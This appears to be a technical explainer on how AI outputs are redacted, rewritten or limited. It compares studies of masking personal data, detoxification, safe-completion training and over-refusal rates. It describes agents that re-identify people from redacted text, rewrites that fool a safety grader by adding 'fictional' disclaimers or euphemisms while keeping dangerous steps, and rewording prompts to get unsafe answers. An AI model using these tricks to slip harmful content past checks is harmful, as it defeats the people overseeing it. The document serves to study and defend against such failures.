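Deletion gives the cleanest text, but the reader may not notice that something is missing. She would notice a placeholder that names the type of information removed, such as {NAME}. If a text mentions several people, however, identical placeholders can make it unreadable. For example, "{NAME} told {NAME} that {NAME} had paid" could describe two people or three. AWS has also shown numbered placeholders, such as [NAME-1]. If the software gives each person the same number throughout, the reader can follow who did what, but all the facts about [NAME-1] also stay linked, which helps anyone trying to identify that person.

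The overseer could also insert a realistic substitute, such as an invented phone number. This is a bad idea in a reply to a customer, who would call a stranger. Substitutes make more sense in text sent to a model. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a program on the user's side that replaces personal details in a query with invented ones of the same type before sending it, then restores the real ones in the reply. In a test with 100 adversarial queries, a language model recovered 1.53% of the original values from text with placeholders and none from text with substitutes. Placeholders therefore hide the missing values fairly well, though the remaining text may still reveal who the person is.

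### What the remaining text still reveals

Suppose the delivery company's assistant summarises complaints for a drivers' training course, and writes: "Maria Okafor, a vet in Aldbrook, says our driver left her insulin on a hot doorstep on 14 July. Tom Reed at the depot took the call." The overseer masks both names:

"{NAME}, a vet in Aldbrook, says our driver left her insulin on a hot doorstep on 14 July. {NAME} at the depot took the call."

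Any driver who can see the delivery log can still work out which customer takes insulin. Say Aldbrook has four vets, the company delivered parcels to 60 people there on 14 July, and the log does not show what was in them.

| Details left in the text | People they fit |
|---|---|
| Job, town and date | 1 |
| Job and town | 4 |
| Town and date | 60 |
| None of these | Every customer who takes insulin |

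Bedrock's filter would leave the job, the date and the town in place, because it has no built-in type for jobs or calendar dates and does not count a town mentioned alone as an address. The course can teach drivers the same lesson without these details by saying, "A customer says our driver left her insulin on a hot doorstep in July."

*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) turns this kind of count into a formal test. Its example is a redacted text that still contains "37-year-old", "female", "nephrologist" and "Brisbane". The method constructs the set of people whom a given attacker cannot rule out as the person described, and the paper proves the statistical conditions under which that set is reliable. If the set contains a million people, the attacker is still far from identifying the person.

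An attacker may not need a private delivery log, because language models can now search the web for matching clues. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews about work, each based on public details of a real person who had disclosed their identity on Reddit, so they knew the right answers. They removed every person's name and asked models to identify the interviewee. To compare defences, they used 143 interviews that at least one of twelve model configurations had already solved. Before any further redaction, the twelve configurations named the right person in 75.1% of attempts on average.

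The researchers then ran the interviews through Presidio, Microsoft's open-source masking tool, which removed the remaining named entities. The average fell only to 62.0%, and the strongest attacker, Kimi K3, still identified 85.3% of the people. Presidio changed 0.42% of the characters. Most of the clues were ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned with a project and a time span.

Choosing the spans differently helped much more. Wen and Li trained a small model on records of the attacks to learn which phrases had identified people. Deleting the phrases it marked lowered the average to 35.1% and changed 2.64% of the characters. Replacing true details with plausible false ones did about as well, at 34.2%, but several attackers treated the contradictions as transcription errors and kept the right name. False details can also lead an attacker to someone unconnected to the text.

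These rates are high partly because the interviewees had all put details about themselves online and the sample left out every interview that no model had solved. A two-sentence reply to one customer offers far fewer clues than an interview. The danger is greatest for long texts that many people can read.

### Masking compared with anonymisation by a language model

A language model can make a clue vaguer instead of removing it, for example by changing "a vet in Aldbrook" to "a professional in a small town". *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) compared this with masking on 53 real interviews from a set that Anthropic published. An earlier attack had traced each of the 53 to a particular person or small group. Three models with web search tried to identify the interviewees from each edited version. To measure what the edits preserved, another model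 searched the edited versions for 4,758 combinations of a fact about an interviewee and a point from the interview.

| Method | Interviewees identified, of 53 | Combinations kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, minimal instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier anonymiser, repeated rewrites | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
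| AURA | 0 to 7 | 72.0 to 76.1% |

The ranges run from the weakest attacker to the strongest. Simply asking a model to anonymise a text does not guarantee a much better result than Presidio. The detailed instructions listed what to preserve as well as what to change, which probably led the model to keep more clues.

AURA, the researchers' own system, first uses a model with web search to list the details that could identify the person, then rewrites the text until a model can no longer infer them. It compares this draft with the original to find which spans changed, writes several sets of replacements for only those spans, and picks a set mainly for how little it reveals. When restricted to the eight attributes that the earlier anonymiser covers, such as age, occupation and income, AURA protected about as well as that anonymiser but kept 72.7% of the combinations instead of 66.3%. So AURA's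 extra protection seems to come from looking for unusual details, and its text seems to be better because it leaves everything else unchanged.

A rewrite can also introduce errors, whereas a placeholder can only hide information. Human raters judged 86.9% of 122 rewrites faithful to the original. Testing a text against an attacker that can run searches also takes time. The five most accurate configurations in *AgentDoxx* averaged between 41 and 258 seconds per interview. An operator can accept that delay before publishing a report, but not while a customer waits for a reply.

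### When the cut makes the rest wrong

Over-redaction, the removal of harmless text, is common in some settings. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) measured it on primary-care text. OpenAI's detector removed 11.46% of the characters that were not personal data, the OpenMed detector removed 8.25%, and a model from the MedDeID project removed 0.29%. Most of the excess came from flagging harmless text as personal data, and little came from removing too much text around actual personal data. Losing a tenth of the harmless text in a medical note could be serious, for example if a detector mistakes a drug for a surname and changes "allergic to penicillin" to "allergic to {NAME}".

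In that case, a doctor can at least see that the drug is missing. But deletion can also produce a sentence that reads well and is false. If the overseer deletes "except Tom Reed" from "Nobody except Tom Reed had a key to the depot", the sentence becomes "Nobody had a key to the depot". Replacing the name with a placeholder keeps the sentence true.

The flagged part may be the safety advice. Suppose an assistant writes, "You can clean the tank with diluted bleach. Never add an acid cleaner, because the mixture gives off a poisonous gas." A monitor for dangerous chemistry might flag the second sentence because it mentions how a poisonous gas forms. If the overseer deletes that sentence, the user still gets the instruction to use bleach but not the warning.

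To avoid this, the overseer should keep an exception, a "not", a limit or a warning with the statement it qualifies, or delete both. A checker can list the claims in the redacted text and look for each one in the original, which would catch "Nobody had a key". This would not catch the missing warning, because the advice to use bleach was in the original too. So the checker also has to read the deleted text and see whether anything that remains depends on it. If something does and can't be deleted too, the overseer should rewrite the answer or block it.

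### Before the model reads or after it writes

An operator can redact the text that goes into a model as well as the text that comes out. If a model never receives a phone number, it cannot leak it in a reply or through a tool. Redacting the input also keeps personal data away from an outside company that runs the model. But the model then has to work without the redacted information.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, measured how redacting prompts affects a model's answers, using 384 prompts that each contained five sensitive statements. They removed one statement at a time, had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer, and scored the answers with a reward model, a program that estimates the quality of a response. Its scores mean little outside this test. When the user wanted a specific task done, removing details about relationships lowered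 the score by 14.25 points, while removing health details raised it by 0.19, presumably because they were mostly irrelevant. Replacing the health details with invented ones scored 14.04 points lower than removing them, because false details can mislead the model. If a substitute turns a user's diabetes into asthma, she gets a meal plan for the wrong illness. When users wanted a personal response, invented health details scored 1.64 points higher than removal, because the model could still reply with sympathy.

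Output redaction can also remove harmful material that the model supplies from its own training, which input redaction cannot do, and it lets the model use all the facts before anything is removed. But sometimes the redacted words are the whole answer. In another of Orkes' examples, a rule removes the word "Paris", so a prompt that asks for the capital of France in one word returns "[REDACTED]".

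Redacting the neighbour's phone number from the input looks like the better choice, because the assistant doesn't need it to say where the parcel is. But Bedrock's filter does not check what tools return, so if the assistant fetches the delivery records through a tool, the company would have to remove the number in its own lookup or rely on masking it in the reply.

The operator also has to decide what happens when the redactor fails. Orkes offers one setting that stops the task and another that logs the error and continues with the original text. It recommends stopping for personal or financial data, because continuing would send out the data the redactor was supposed to remove.

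## Rewriting an answer or an image

An overseer can't fix every harmful output by cutting part of it. Suppose a customer asks the delivery company's assistant for the second time where her parcel is, and the assistant writes: "If you'd bothered to read our email, you'd know it's at number 14. Even you should be able to find that." Deleting the second sentence leaves the sneer in the first, and deleting both removes the answer. A rewrite can give her the location without the contempt: "Your parcel is at number 14. The details are in our email."

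Dangerous instructions can be spread throughout an answer too. Wu and colleagues built a system that replaces harmful concepts with harmless ones as a model writes. In one test it changed about 63% of the tokens in harmful answers, and the share was nearly the same in each quarter of the answer. It also changed about 11% of the tokens in safe answers, so the figures partly reflect how readily the system edits. Even so, an overseer redacting these harmful answers would probably have had to remove most of each one.

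How much of an output a rewrite can keep depends on whether the harm is in the wording or the information. The harm in an insult is mostly in the wording, so a rewriter can often remove it and keep the message. In a guide to breaking into a computer network, the information itself is harmful, so a rewrite that keeps more of the meaning is more dangerous. In Wu and colleagues' test, one frequent change was to replace instructions for cyberattacks with a refusal, which gives the reader no more than a block would.

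Some abusive posts contain no harmless message to preserve. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in "text detoxification", which means rewriting abusive posts in neutral language. For the French part, a language model first judged whether each sentence could be rewritten without a drastic change of content. It rejected 22% of the toxic sentences and about half of the most toxic ones. The Japanese annotator considered 3,488 sentences from an anonymous forum and rewrote only 600, mostly because the others were abusive from beginning to end. The competition's scores therefore measure performance on text that a person or model had already judged fit to rewrite.

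### The procedure

A careful overseer would rewrite an output in five steps:

1. State the fault in one sentence, such as "the reply insults the customer".
2. Make the smallest change that removes the fault.
3. Have a separate checker compare the result with the original and the request. The checker judges whether the harm is gone and whether the harmless content is still there.
4. If the result fails, send the checker's reasons back to the rewriter, for at most two or three rounds.
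5. If it still fails, block it.

The checker has to judge both politeness and meaning, because "Thank you for your patience" is polite but leaves out where the customer's parcel is. The competition's organisers likewise treated rewriting, checking the meaning and checking for offence as three tasks, and let annotators skip any text they couldn't make harmless.

An overseer can't assume that a rewrite has worked just because a capable model produced it. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), language models rewrote toxic text, and a small fraction of the results were still toxic. The limit on rounds gives a bad edit fewer chances to pass by luck.

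### Editing images in rounds

In *SafeEditor*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied a similar loop to images. Their model, also called SafeEditor, can both read and produce images. It receives a user's request and the image another model made from it, then writes a short assessment of the image against a content policy. If it finds a fault, it describes a small change, produces an edited image and assesses the result. The loop ends when it writes an assessment without producing a new image. SafeEditor therefore decides when its own edits are good enough, with no separate checker.

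To train it, the researchers collected 27,253 requests, of which 5,500 were safe and 21,753 were unsafe. The unsafe ones covered sexual content, violence, harassment, hate, illegal activity and shocking images. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a picture for each request. For each unsafe request, GPT-4o compared the picture with the policy, explained any fault and wrote a slightly altered request, from which Stable Diffusion drew a new picture. This continued for up to four rounds. Of the unsafe requests, 12,595 had one round, 6,617 had two, 753 had three and 1,788 had four. More had four rounds than three, probably because difficult cases stopped at the limit.

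The main safety test used an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and about 4,900 requests meant to produce harmful images. The researchers compared SafeEditor with SAFREE and PromptGuard, which act on the request before the generator has finished a picture. A higher CLIP score means the image matches the request better.

| Method | Safe images | Unsafe images per 1,000 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
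| None | 85.26% | 147 | 33.57 |
| SafeEditor | 94.35% | 57 | 32.55 |
| SAFREE | 93.84% | 62 | 32.34 |
| PromptGuard | 96.92% | 31 | 25.06 |

PromptGuard produced the safest images, but they matched the requests much less well. SafeEditor lost only about one point of CLIP score. Some loss is desirable, since a successful edit of a violent picture should match a violent request less closely. SafeEditor's advantage over SAFREE is small enough that it could be due to chance.

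SafeEditor also left nearly two in five of the unsafe images unsafe, assuming it made no safe image unsafe. That share includes images it wrongly accepted without editing as well as failed edits, but it is far above the 2.8% break-even rate in the earlier example. An operator could reasonably use SafeEditor for mildly shocking pictures, but would need a separate filter behind it for anything worse.

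GPT-4o judged which images were safe, and it had also written the assessments SafeEditor learned from. If GPT-4o misses some kind of harm, SafeEditor may have learned to miss it too, and the test would not show this. GPT-4o also rated how well each image served the intention behind an unsafe request. SafeEditor came first with 1.878 out of 3, but images scored higher for abstract or artistic treatment, the style SafeEditor's designers favour.

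### Why the comparison with filters is unfair

SafeEditor's false positive rate looks low compared with those of four filters. On one set of requests it was 0.35%, while the filters ranged from 0.78% to 37.67%. On two other sets it was 0% and 0.13%, while the filters ranged from 0.83% to 31.42%.

However, the researchers counted a filter as rejecting an image as soon as it flagged the image, but counted SafeEditor as doing so only if it still hadn't accepted the image after three rounds of editing. If SafeEditor flagged a harmless image, changed it and accepted the new version, that did not count as an error, although the user got a different image. An editor that altered every harmless image once and then accepted it would have a false positive rate of zero. A fair comparison would count every harmless image that SafeEditor altered and measure how much value each one lost.

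An edit can remove much of what makes an image useful. In one training example, the original picture showed a person holding an insulting sign, and GPT-4o changed the request to "A person holding a sign with a positive message". The new picture is harmless, but it would be useless for an article about bullying. In another case, a user asked for a real image of a mouth full of bacteria, and SafeEditor proposed abstract, non-realistic textures. A dentist preparing a leaflet would have been better off with a refusal, which would at least make clear that they need to get the picture elsewhere.

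Zhang and colleagues also trained a variant of SafeEditor without the written assessments. It produced fewer unsafe images, but its images matched the requests less well. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the standard version had the better CLIP score on over 400 more images than the variant did. Stating the fault in writing before editing therefore seems to help the editor keep what the user asked for, even though it doesn't make the result safer.

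The editor should also see the request in every round. The standard training examples showed it only in the first round, so later edits can drift from it. A version that received the request each time, along with an instruction to apply the policy, produced fewer unsafe images. Its images also matched requests better with Stable Diffusion 3.5, but slightly worse with 1.4. More rounds made the images safer, but after several, the researchers saw "over-caution" and lower overall quality.

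### How much meaning survives in text

Studies of text detoxification usually give each rewrite three scores between 0 and 1 and multiply them:

*J* = harmlessness × similarity to the original meaning × fluency.

Multiplying the scores gives an unchanged insult almost no marks, whereas averaging them could give it two-thirds for being fluent and identical to the original.

*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025) describes an entry in the competition, a trained version of Google's Gemma 3 that averaged 0.685 across nine languages. GPT-4 averaged 0.637, and deleting every word on a list of toxic terms averaged 0.536. Rewriting abuse therefore usually works better than redacting it. Amharic was an exception, where deletion scored 0.461 and the system 0.446, and about 30% of the Amharic rewrites the researchers sampled were ungrammatical or meaningless.

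The 0.685 may also overstate what an overseer could achieve. The system drew three rewrites of each sentence, scored them with the help of a neutral version written by a person, and kept the best. An overseer has no such version. The prompt told the model to identify the toxic parts, work out the meaning, rewrite it neutrally and check the result. Adding these instructions raised the score on the development data only from 0.643 to 0.650, so asking a model to check its own work does not replace a separate checker.

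Dang and D'Elia's review of the output found that the system sometimes edited too little and sometimes too much. In one French post, it replaced a sexual slur with "idiots", which is milder but still an insult. In Hebrew, it sometimes removed political criticism that wasn't toxic and sometimes left hostility in place.

*AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026) gives fuller evidence from human readers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrote 10,500 abusive Arabic posts in Modern Standard Arabic and three dialects. One post that meant "No, you are the dog, you pig" became a complaint that the other person was behaving unacceptably. Three native speakers judged 2,400 of the rewrites.

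| Rewrites | Offence removed | Meaning kept | New content added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, standard Arabic | 92.9% | 92.6% | 12.4% |
| Gemini, dialects | 91.9 to 92.4% | 89.4 to 91.7% | 13.8 to 17.5% |
| GPT-5, standard Arabic | 87.3% | 86.3% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5, dialects | 87.3 to 87.6% | 91.6 to 91.8% | 24.2 to 24.8% |

The results in each column are fairly good, but a rewrite has to succeed on all three. Depending on how much the failures overlap, 73% to 88% of Gemini's standard Arabic rewrites did so, compared with 54% to 75% of GPT-5's Gulf Arabic rewrites. Some of the added content may come from converting posts into another dialect, which an overseer wouldn't normally do. But El-Haj had already regenerated refusals and rewrites that substantially changed the meaning, and a native speaker had checked the replacements. A live system without that reviewer would probably do worse.

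The models also made large changes, altering between 62% and 85% of the characters, compared with 33% in an older set of Arabic rewrites by people, though the posts in that set were much milder. Heavy rewriting can weaken what the writer meant. El-Haj warns that automatic detoxification may sanitise legitimate political speech or remove important evidence of abuse. For a model's own output, the first of these risks is that a firm warning becomes a gentle suggestion. "Do not drive after taking this" is already polite, and changing it to "You may prefer not to drive" would probably make a drowsy patient more likely to drive.

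Skilled people also soften text when they rewrite it. An experienced linguistic annotator wrote all of the 600 French rewrites, and Dementieva and colleagues had a language model assess them. The model rated 96% as inoffensive and only about 3% as having lost some of the content, but it rated another 24% as having lost emotional intensity.

### Why similarity scores can mislead

Automated measures of meaning can miss differences that people notice. In *AraDetox*, a program that compares the meaning of texts gave GPT-5's standard Arabic rewrites an average similarity of 0.924 and Gemini's 0.919, but human readers found that GPT-5 had failed to keep the meaning nearly twice as often as Gemini. A similarity score can stay high when a rewrite drops a "not" or changes who did what, because the topic and most of the words are the same.

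Comparing a rewrite with a human-written one has the opposite weakness, since two good rewrites may share few words. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) tested a common measure of this kind, which counts shared character sequences and had been used to score fluency. In five of nine languages, including English, it had almost no correlation with people's fluency ratings. Newer measures that use the original, the rewrite and the human version together did better, but in some languages they still correlated only weakly with people's ratings.

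A language model trained on human preferences may not be a reliable judge either. When the competition's organisers rescored the entries with such a model, Dang and D'Elia's system fell from first place to third. For French, the model scored the system's rewrites at 0.889 and the annotator's own at only 0.724. The system's rewrites may have been better, but it seems at least as likely that the model scores blander text higher.

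### Models trained to correct other models

Detoxification studies mostly edit posts that people wrote, while correction models edit answers from language models. This approach goes back to Aligner, a 2024 method that trained a separate model to correct another model's answers. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS*, added a router that first classifies the harm as profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence or a general category, then passes the answer to a corrector trained for that category.

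The router and the correctors are small additions to the model that wrote the answer, so they can reuse its earlier computations. This keeps the wait before the first word roughly constant as a conversation grows. Adding them requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model from another provider can't do it itself.

Campbell and colleagues report that the router scored above 80% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The evidence for the correctors is weaker. Two language models compared each correction with the original answer, but only on the relevant kind of harm. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison may not show whether the correction still answers the question. A flat refusal could therefore score well. The trained correctors also did only about as well as the ordinary Granite models they were built from.

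The training data makes loss of meaning more likely. Many of the "corrections" were new, safe answers to the same question rather than edits. In one example, the unsafe answer begins to explain how to manipulate someone, and the correction offers to help and asks what the user wants to know. A corrector trained on such pairs learns to replace the first answer instead of keeping its useful parts. *Text Detoxification* (2025) criticises an earlier rewriter, DetoxLLM, for removing toxicity but keeping little of the meaning, and trains its own model with rewards for both removing toxicity and preserving meaning.

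The system also corrects only one kind of harm at a time. If an answer is both violent and prejudiced, the corrector for violence may leave the prejudice in. The operator could send the corrected answer back through the router, but each pass adds delay and might remove something useful.

Corrected answers can also serve as training data. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) studied models that had learned broader misbehaviour from harmful examples, such as bad medical advice. Correcting a quarter of the examples reduced the misbehaviour more than deleting that quarter did. Explicitly telling the rewriter to make the text safe was not measurably better than just asking for a correction. These results suggest that operators who train on past answers should keep good corrections, but they don't show how often a live rewrite succeeds.

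### Edits that satisfy only the grader

A rewriter can also change the grader's verdict without removing the harm. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) came across this in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, while studying why annotators label texts unsafe. For each annotator, they fitted a simple model that predicted the annotator's labels from the topics in a text, such as weapons or drugs. GPT-4o then made the smallest edits to unsafe answers that would change the simple model's prediction. If the annotator's label changed too, the simple model had probably identified what the annotator was responding to.

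In the published examples, GPT-4o was the annotator as well as the editor, and it labelled all of the following edits safe:

- An answer about making an illegal drug lost the names of the chemicals and became much less specific.
- An answer about sending a bomb became one about sending a gift, but kept the advice on not getting caught.
- An answer about smuggling drugs through an airport now referred to "personal items", but most of the hiding places were still there.
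- An answer about making a petrol bomb kept all of its instructions and gained a final note calling it fictional.

The first edit removed real information from the bomb answer, turning it into harmless nonsense. The other two edits left the dangerous advice in place, and the person who had asked about smuggling would easily work out what "personal items" meant.

GPT-4o was following its instructions, which were to change a prediction, with no mention of making the text safe. But an overseer creates the same incentive if it trains a rewriter on a grader's approval, or keeps asking for new versions until the grader accepts one. The easiest acceptable edit may be to add a disclaimer, much as apologies made unchanged answers look safer in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study. In Oesterling and colleagues' comparison of five language models as graders, any two disagreed on 10% to 20% of the texts,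 so a slight change to a borderline answer may be enough to get a different label.

Several precautions make it harder for a harmful rewrite to pass the check. The checker can be a different model from the rewriter, and the overseer can remove disclaimers, apologies and claims of fiction before the checker sees the text. The checker should also see the user's request, because a vague phrase may be clear to the person who asked. It can then list the steps in the original that would help someone do harm and look for each one in the rewrite, even under another name. If any of those steps remain after the last round of rewriting, the overseer should block the answer.

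## Letting the model write its own limited answer

The rewriters discussed so far repair an answer after a model has written it. A model can also limit its own answer from the start by giving only the part that is safe to share.

Suppose someone asks the delivery company's assistant how thieves steal parcels from doorsteps. The question is dual-use, meaning the answer could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Most people who ask probably want to protect their parcels, but a thief could ask in the same words. The assistant could explain that thieves look for boxes they can see from the street, and suggest a locker, without describing how to follow a van or avoid a door camera.

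### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI's earlier models learned to judge a request and then either answer it in full or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of this training failing in o3. The request was for the battery, wiring and current needed to light a firework material from a distance. o3 supplied the figures when the request read like a technical exercise but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although both versions asked for the same information.

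Safe-completion, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, trains the model to consider what its answer would contain, not only what the user seems to intend. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for general readers, notes that the user making the firework request could be planning a holiday display, doing a school project or building explosives. GPT-5 declined to give figures even for the technical version of the request. It referred the user to professional standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

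The training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a request together with OpenAI's safety policy for that subject, and answers in one of three ways:

- **Direct answer:** it answers a harmless request in full.
- **Safe-completion:** it gives general guidance, without working instructions, when the policy restricts the subject but doesn't forbid it.
- **Refusal with redirection:** it declines a request that it can't safely answer even in part, briefly explains why and suggests something else.

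Another model, which can also read the policy, discards the unsafe examples. The new model then learns from the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. The requests no longer include the policy text, so the model has to learn to recall and apply it.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One reward model gives each answer a safety score *s* and another gives it a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. An answer that fully complies with the policy gets *s* = 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a mild or borderline one gets something in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a useful alternative. The reward is

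*r* = *h* × *s*.

(This *r* is a reward, not the residual harm rate.) With some invented scores, possible answers to the question about parcel thieves might compare like this:

| Answer | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for stealing parcels | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| General overview and ways to protect a parcel | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
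| The same overview with one borderline detail | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The full instructions are the most helpful answer, but they receive no reward because the two scores are multiplied. If the scores were averaged, the instructions would receive 0.48, nearly as much as the flat refusal's 0.55. Multiplication also gives the flat refusal a low reward, so training favors answers that offer something useful the model can safely provide.

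The last row shows a weakness. Adding a risky detail improves an answer's overall score whenever it raises *h* by a larger proportion than it lowers *s*. Here *h* rises by a third and *s* falls by a fifth, so the borderline answer scores higher than the fully compliant one. The method therefore depends on a safety scorer that penalizes small violations heavily enough.

OpenAI also changed what counts as safe. Under its earlier policy on illegal activity, the model had to refuse any request for advice on wrongdoing, or anything that closely resembled one. The new test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example. But if a user makes a harmful intent clear, such as by saying they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise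 allow.

### OpenAI's tests

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illegal activity, and collected four answers to each. They compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in their safety training. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Both models were in actual use, but they also differed in general training and ability.

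In the production pair, the share of safe answers rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, the new training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the others. So some of GPT-5's advantage on malicious prompts probably came from its other improvements.

Safe answers also became more helpful. The largest gain in the controlled pair was on malicious prompts, at more than one point on a four-point scale. But a flat refusal scores 1 and an answer that only teaches the user about safety scores 2, so replacing a refusal with a short lecture gains a point. In one of the training examples, a user asks whether they can walk out of a shop with a pair of earbuds in their bag. The model explains that this is theft and advises them to save up. This is a reasonable answer, but most people who wanted to steal the earbuds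 would not find it helpful.

One exception was malicious prompts about illegal activity, where the safe-completion model in the controlled pair was slightly less safe than the one trained to refuse. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures are probably mild. The reward formula could produce this pattern if the safety scorer is lenient about small violations, though they did not test that explanation. The result still matters to an operator who expects deliberate attackers, because this category includes weapons and cybercrime.

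The evidence that failures became milder is strongest for biology, where the researchers used 620 prompts. There, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the number of these riskier answers fell proportionally more than the percentages did. Milder failures would be an improvement even if they were just as frequent, because an overseer can tolerate more of them.

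OpenAI's automated graders applied the company's safety policy, which training had rewarded the models for following. Human reviewers provided a more independent check because they didn't see the policy. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, and three to five people judged each comparison.

| Pair | Safe answers, refusal training | Safe answers, safe-completion | Refusal-trained answer more helpful | Safe-completion answer more helpful |
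|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The safety gain in the controlled pair is small, but the share of answers reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. The preference for helpfulness is much larger, but a reviewer comparing two answers side by side may be more patient with a partial one than a user who needed the missing part.

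A smaller experiment outside OpenAI suggests one reason training on flat refusals works badly. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the refusals in a training set into a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help", and the reasons that followed. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on both parts and another on the reasons alone. In one test set of harmless but alarming-looking questions, the first copy answered 39% and the second answered 71%. The first copy refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Both copies complied with 2% of harmful requests in one test, but in another the first complied with 2% and the second with 6%. The stock sentence seems to teach a model to react to alarming words, and removing it from the training data may slightly weaken the model's safety.

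### What later system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares successive models on difficult conversations based on real use. The table gives the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policy.

| Subject | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illegal behaviour | 95.5% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
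| Self-harm | 92.6% | 96.1% | 98.7% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Hate | 80.8% | 92.7% | 94.3% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Gore | 80.0% | 87.7% | 83.1% | 80.0% | 70.8% |

Scores improved steadily only for hate, and they got worse for gore, where the two smaller GPT-5.6 models scored only about 60%. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. To estimate everyday rates, it took past conversations with GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each. From these replies, OpenAI predicted about the same overall rate of violations as before, with policy-breaking sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

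OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a misleadingly named "safe completion rate". The rate measures only whether the model's reply and actions break the policy, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gave a very similar measure the clearer name "not_unsafe". The company tests separately for needless refusals. It reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 at both handling harmful requests safely and helping with legitimate ones, and that it adds fewer unnecessary caveats. An operator needs both the safe completion rate and the results on needless refusals to tell whether a model gives useful limited answers or simply refuses more.

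The Astra card also includes tests for agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending messages. These tests judge what the model does as well as what it writes. This matters because a model could write a limited reply while carrying out the harmful request in full.

SecureBio's outside evaluation, *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found that GPT-5.6 answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. If the test counts a harmless partial answer as a failure to refuse, the 66% makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Refusal tests generally have this problem with models that learned to do something other than refuse.

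For GPT-5.6, OpenAI supplemented the model's own restraint with classifiers that read its internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. In tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still have to catch the remaining attempts, about one in twelve.

### Why a vague answer can still be harmful

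Safe-completion often means answering in general terms, which isn't always safe. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts, each about a single underlying task. Each set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version, plus four rewordings of the dual-use one. They gave the prompts to 20 models and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers.

The models rarely refused the dual-use prompts outright. The researchers sorted the other answers by how the model responded:

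| Response to a dual-use prompt | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General answer to the original question | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the question | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original question | 22% | 52% |

General answers were unsafe about as often as direct ones. But models may choose vagueness when the question is most dangerous, so making an answer vaguer could still make it safer. The grader was also less reliable on dual-use answers. Its severity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, differed from people's by 0.78 on average, while individual people differed from the others by 0.56. The result still makes sense, because a general account of how parcel thieves choose houses could help a thief, while an answer about how to protect a parcel can be specific and practical without helping a thief much.

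Models' limited answers were still useful when they were safe. When a model safely answered both the benign and dual-use versions of a task, its helpfulness score was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the drop in score on dual-use prompts came from unsafe answers, which scored zero. GPT-5.4, which had safe-completion training, had the best overall score for safe, helpful answers, though it had also written the test prompts.

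The models were inconsistent, however. When the researchers tested five wordings of a dual-use prompt, all five answers were safe only 53% of the time. All five were unsafe in 21% of cases, and in the remaining 25% safety depended on the wording. A user who gets a suitably limited answer may therefore get an unsafe one by rewording the request.

### How users react

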